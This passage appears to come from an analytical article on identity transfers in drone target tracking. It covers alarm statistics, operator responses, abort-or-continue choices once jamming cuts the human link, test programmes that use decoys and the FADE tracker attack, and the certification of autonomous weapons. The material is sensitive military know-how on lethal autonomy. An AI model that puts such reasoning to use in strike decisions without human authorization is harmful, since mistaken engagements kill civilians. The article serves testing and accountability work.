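Poor frames raise the score and good frames lower it. The software uses only earlier frames to set $\lambda_t$, which controls how strongly each frame counts. An alert sounds when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alert. If that chance is 10 percent, the alert sounds at a score of 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.55, $\lambda_t$ is 0.9 and the quality drops to 0.25, each frame multiplies the score by 1.27, so a score of 1 passes 10 after ten frames. As long as the expected quality never falls below $\epsilon$, the chance of ever sounding an alert stays at or below 10 percent, however long the video runs.

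Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested this with two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections. False alerts stayed below 10 percent. The average delay ranged from 21 to 178 frames across the collections, or roughly 0.9 to 5.9 seconds, and the longest would take up most of a nine-second final approach.

These results also used scores calculated from the target's true position, which a weapon in flight doesn't have. An alarm that relies on the tracker's own confidence can fail completely. In a video of a sheep, one confidence measure stayed high while the tracker drifted off the animal, so no alert sounded. In an identity transfer, the tracker locks onto a different object, and Monroy Muñoz and colleagues explain that a tracker's internal signals can't distinguish such a lock from a real recovery.

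Automatic correction has produced modest gains so far. Inoue and colleagues' correction takes only about a millisecond per frame but raised HOTA by an average of just 0.38 points. On the final test of a pedestrian benchmark, Ju and colleagues' tracker made 837 switches, the same number as the tracker they built it on. Both trackers ran at fewer than six frames per second on a desktop graphics processor, which is too slow for a drone diving at a truck.

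### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of engagements contain an identity transfer, and that an alarm detects 90 percent of them but also sounds in 5 percent of engagements without one. Out of 10,000 engagements, 200 contain a transfer, and the alarm detects 180 of those and misses 20. It also sounds in 490 of the other 9,800. Of the 670 alarms, 180, or about 27 percent, are correct. Of the 9,330 engagements without an alarm, 20, or about 0.2 percent, contain a transfer.

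The detector from Huang and colleagues would do worse. If its published rates applied to whole engagements, about one alarm in six would be real, and about 1 percent of unflagged engagements would still contain a transfer.

An operator who finds that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them. Each dismissal would usually be right, but a 27 percent chance of hitting the wrong truck is far too high for most strikes. An alarm should therefore trigger a check, so that the operator doesn't have to guess whether it is real. The table compares responses in the 10,000 engagements, assuming that every attack not called off reaches the object the weapon is following.

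| Response to an alarm | Strikes on the wrong object | Attacks on the right object called off |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 200 | 0 |
| Ignore half, abort on half | 110 | 245 |
| Always abort | 20 | 490 |
| Check again, with 90 percent accuracy | 38 | 49 |

Rechecking the target's identity prevents nearly as many wrong strikes as always aborting, and calls off only a tenth as many correct attacks. This assumes the check is 90 percent accurate, which is optimistic if it uses the same blurred picture that put the target's identity in doubt.

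The display can make the operator more likely to check that the tracked object is still the approved target. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires interfaces to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. An alarm for a possible identity switch could automatically suspend the authorization and show the image from the time of approval beside the current one. The operator would then have to act to resume the attack, so the strike wouldn't go ahead if they missed the alarm.

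### When jamming has cut the link

A person needs a communications link to recheck the target, and armed forces use automatic final guidance largely because jamming cuts that link. This safeguard therefore tends to be unavailable in the attacks where the weapon relies most on its own lock. Commanders can reduce the problem with fiber-optic control or an earlier check, but they still have to decide what a weapon should do if doubt arises after the link is lost.

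Suppose that in each of 100 attacks, the tracking system gives a 90 percent confidence that the weapon is still following the authorized truck. If the weapons all abort, they hit nothing. If they all continue, about 90 hit the authorized truck and 10 hit another.

Aborting has the strongest humanitarian case on a road with civilian traffic, since it prevents deaths from mistaken identity. It also has a military case, because losing a drone may be less harmful than striking a friendly vehicle. But aborting leaves the mortar intact, and it may kill civilians later. An enemy who learns the rule could also stop attacks by driving valuable trucks under bridges in pairs.

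Continuing an attack when the target's identity is in doubt makes more military sense where jammers protect the most valuable targets, because aborting would leave them safe. The humanitarian objection is weaker if every nearby vehicle belongs to an enemy convoy, since a weapon that switched targets would probably hit another lawful one. The Department of Defense directive does not rule out this choice, stating that minimizing failures doesn't mean avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets".

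A commander could also let the machine attack any vehicle that fits a description, so that it no longer has to keep track of one truck. This could help against a scattered tank formation, and a weapon with several lawful targets might choose one farther from houses. But the operator's checks on the original target wouldn't apply to the new one. Just Security says that letting a swarm hunt for single tanks after their formation breaks up would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval. It would also be unclear how to hold the commander responsible if the swarm broke the law. For truck A, this is the worst of the options, because "white pickup" describes many civilian vehicles.

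The decision to abort when the target's identity is in doubt should therefore depend on what else is on the road. If the lookalikes are likely to be civilian, the weapon should abort. The commander has to make that choice before launch, while there is still a link.

### A test that counts transfers

No standard benchmark measures how often a weapon hits an object other than the authorized one, but a test team could measure this directly. The team would have an operator authorize one vehicle, then run the tracker, the handover and the final approach with an unarmed drone. The runs should include:

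- decoys of the same model and color, some with a small visible difference
- crossings at different distances and speeds
- gaps of different lengths, including runs in which the target stays under the bridge and only a decoy comes out
- changes of camera, drone and operator
- jamming that cuts the link at different moments

Video and satellite positions can't reliably distinguish two identical trucks driving side by side, so each truck should carry a short-range beacon that the drone can't detect. A log would record the authorized vehicle, every change of track number or sensor, every alarm and response, and the vehicle the drone reached. The main result is the share of completed approaches that end at the wrong vehicle. The team should report aborts separately, because a weapon that always aborted would otherwise get a perfect score.

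Some of the team should act as adversaries, because the directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". Inoue and colleagues mention FADE, an attack that manipulates a tracker's internal summaries to cause identity switches. The team can also deliberately swap two numbers on an operator's screen. This would show how many operators notice and how long they take, and would supply enough transfers to test an alarm.

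A Senate committee's draft defense bill would support part of this program. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require records of target-selection data and logic, and a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. An identity switch that the software corrected just before impact would be worth recording as a near miss, because the strike's result would not reveal it. The bill would assign the testing to a Pentagon office whose funding would fall by two-thirds under this year's budget request.

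### How many trials are enough

If the true rate of transfers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $p$, testers need this chance to be at most 5 percent:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single transfer |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
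| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

If one transfer occurs, supporting a rate below 1 percent takes 473 trials instead of 299.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so three hundred runs on an empty road can't show how the tracker performs around bridges. Testing three degrees of resemblance and three lengths of gap, each with and without a sensor change, gives 18 combinations. Showing a transfer rate below 1 percent in every combination would take 299 trials of each, or 5,382 in total, all without a transfer. Simulation could cover many of these trials if field trials confirmed that it was realistic. A change to the tracking software may also make the earlier results unreliable, and the directive requires further testing after such changes.

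### Certifying the weapon instead of relying on the operator

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion article by a former Navy fighter pilot and robotics professor, argues for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control, on the grounds that people in combat work under time pressure with poor information. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. An investigation counted 130 human errors behind the shootdown. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

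Under the proposal, people would approve the target and the conditions of attack in advance. Separate tests would have to show that the weapon identifies targets better than people would in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would share the burden of proof and lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want their use to remain under meaningful human control. A good test score also doesn't answer the ICRC's objection to leaving legal judgments to a machine. The article concedes that engineers didn't know how to test such systems for possible errors or predict how they would behave in unforeseen conditions.

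Identity transfers are easier to test than target recognition in general, because in each run the drone either reached the authorized truck or didn't. "Better than a human" is a poor standard for this test, because two identical trucks coming out from under a bridge would confuse a person too. A weapon could beat human operators and still hit the wrong truck often. A certificate would need to set a maximum rate of wrong strikes and require the weapon to abort when it can't distinguish the trucks.

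Certifying the weapon also can't correct a mistake in the approval. In 1999, an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, so even a bomb that had passed every accuracy test would have hit the embassy.
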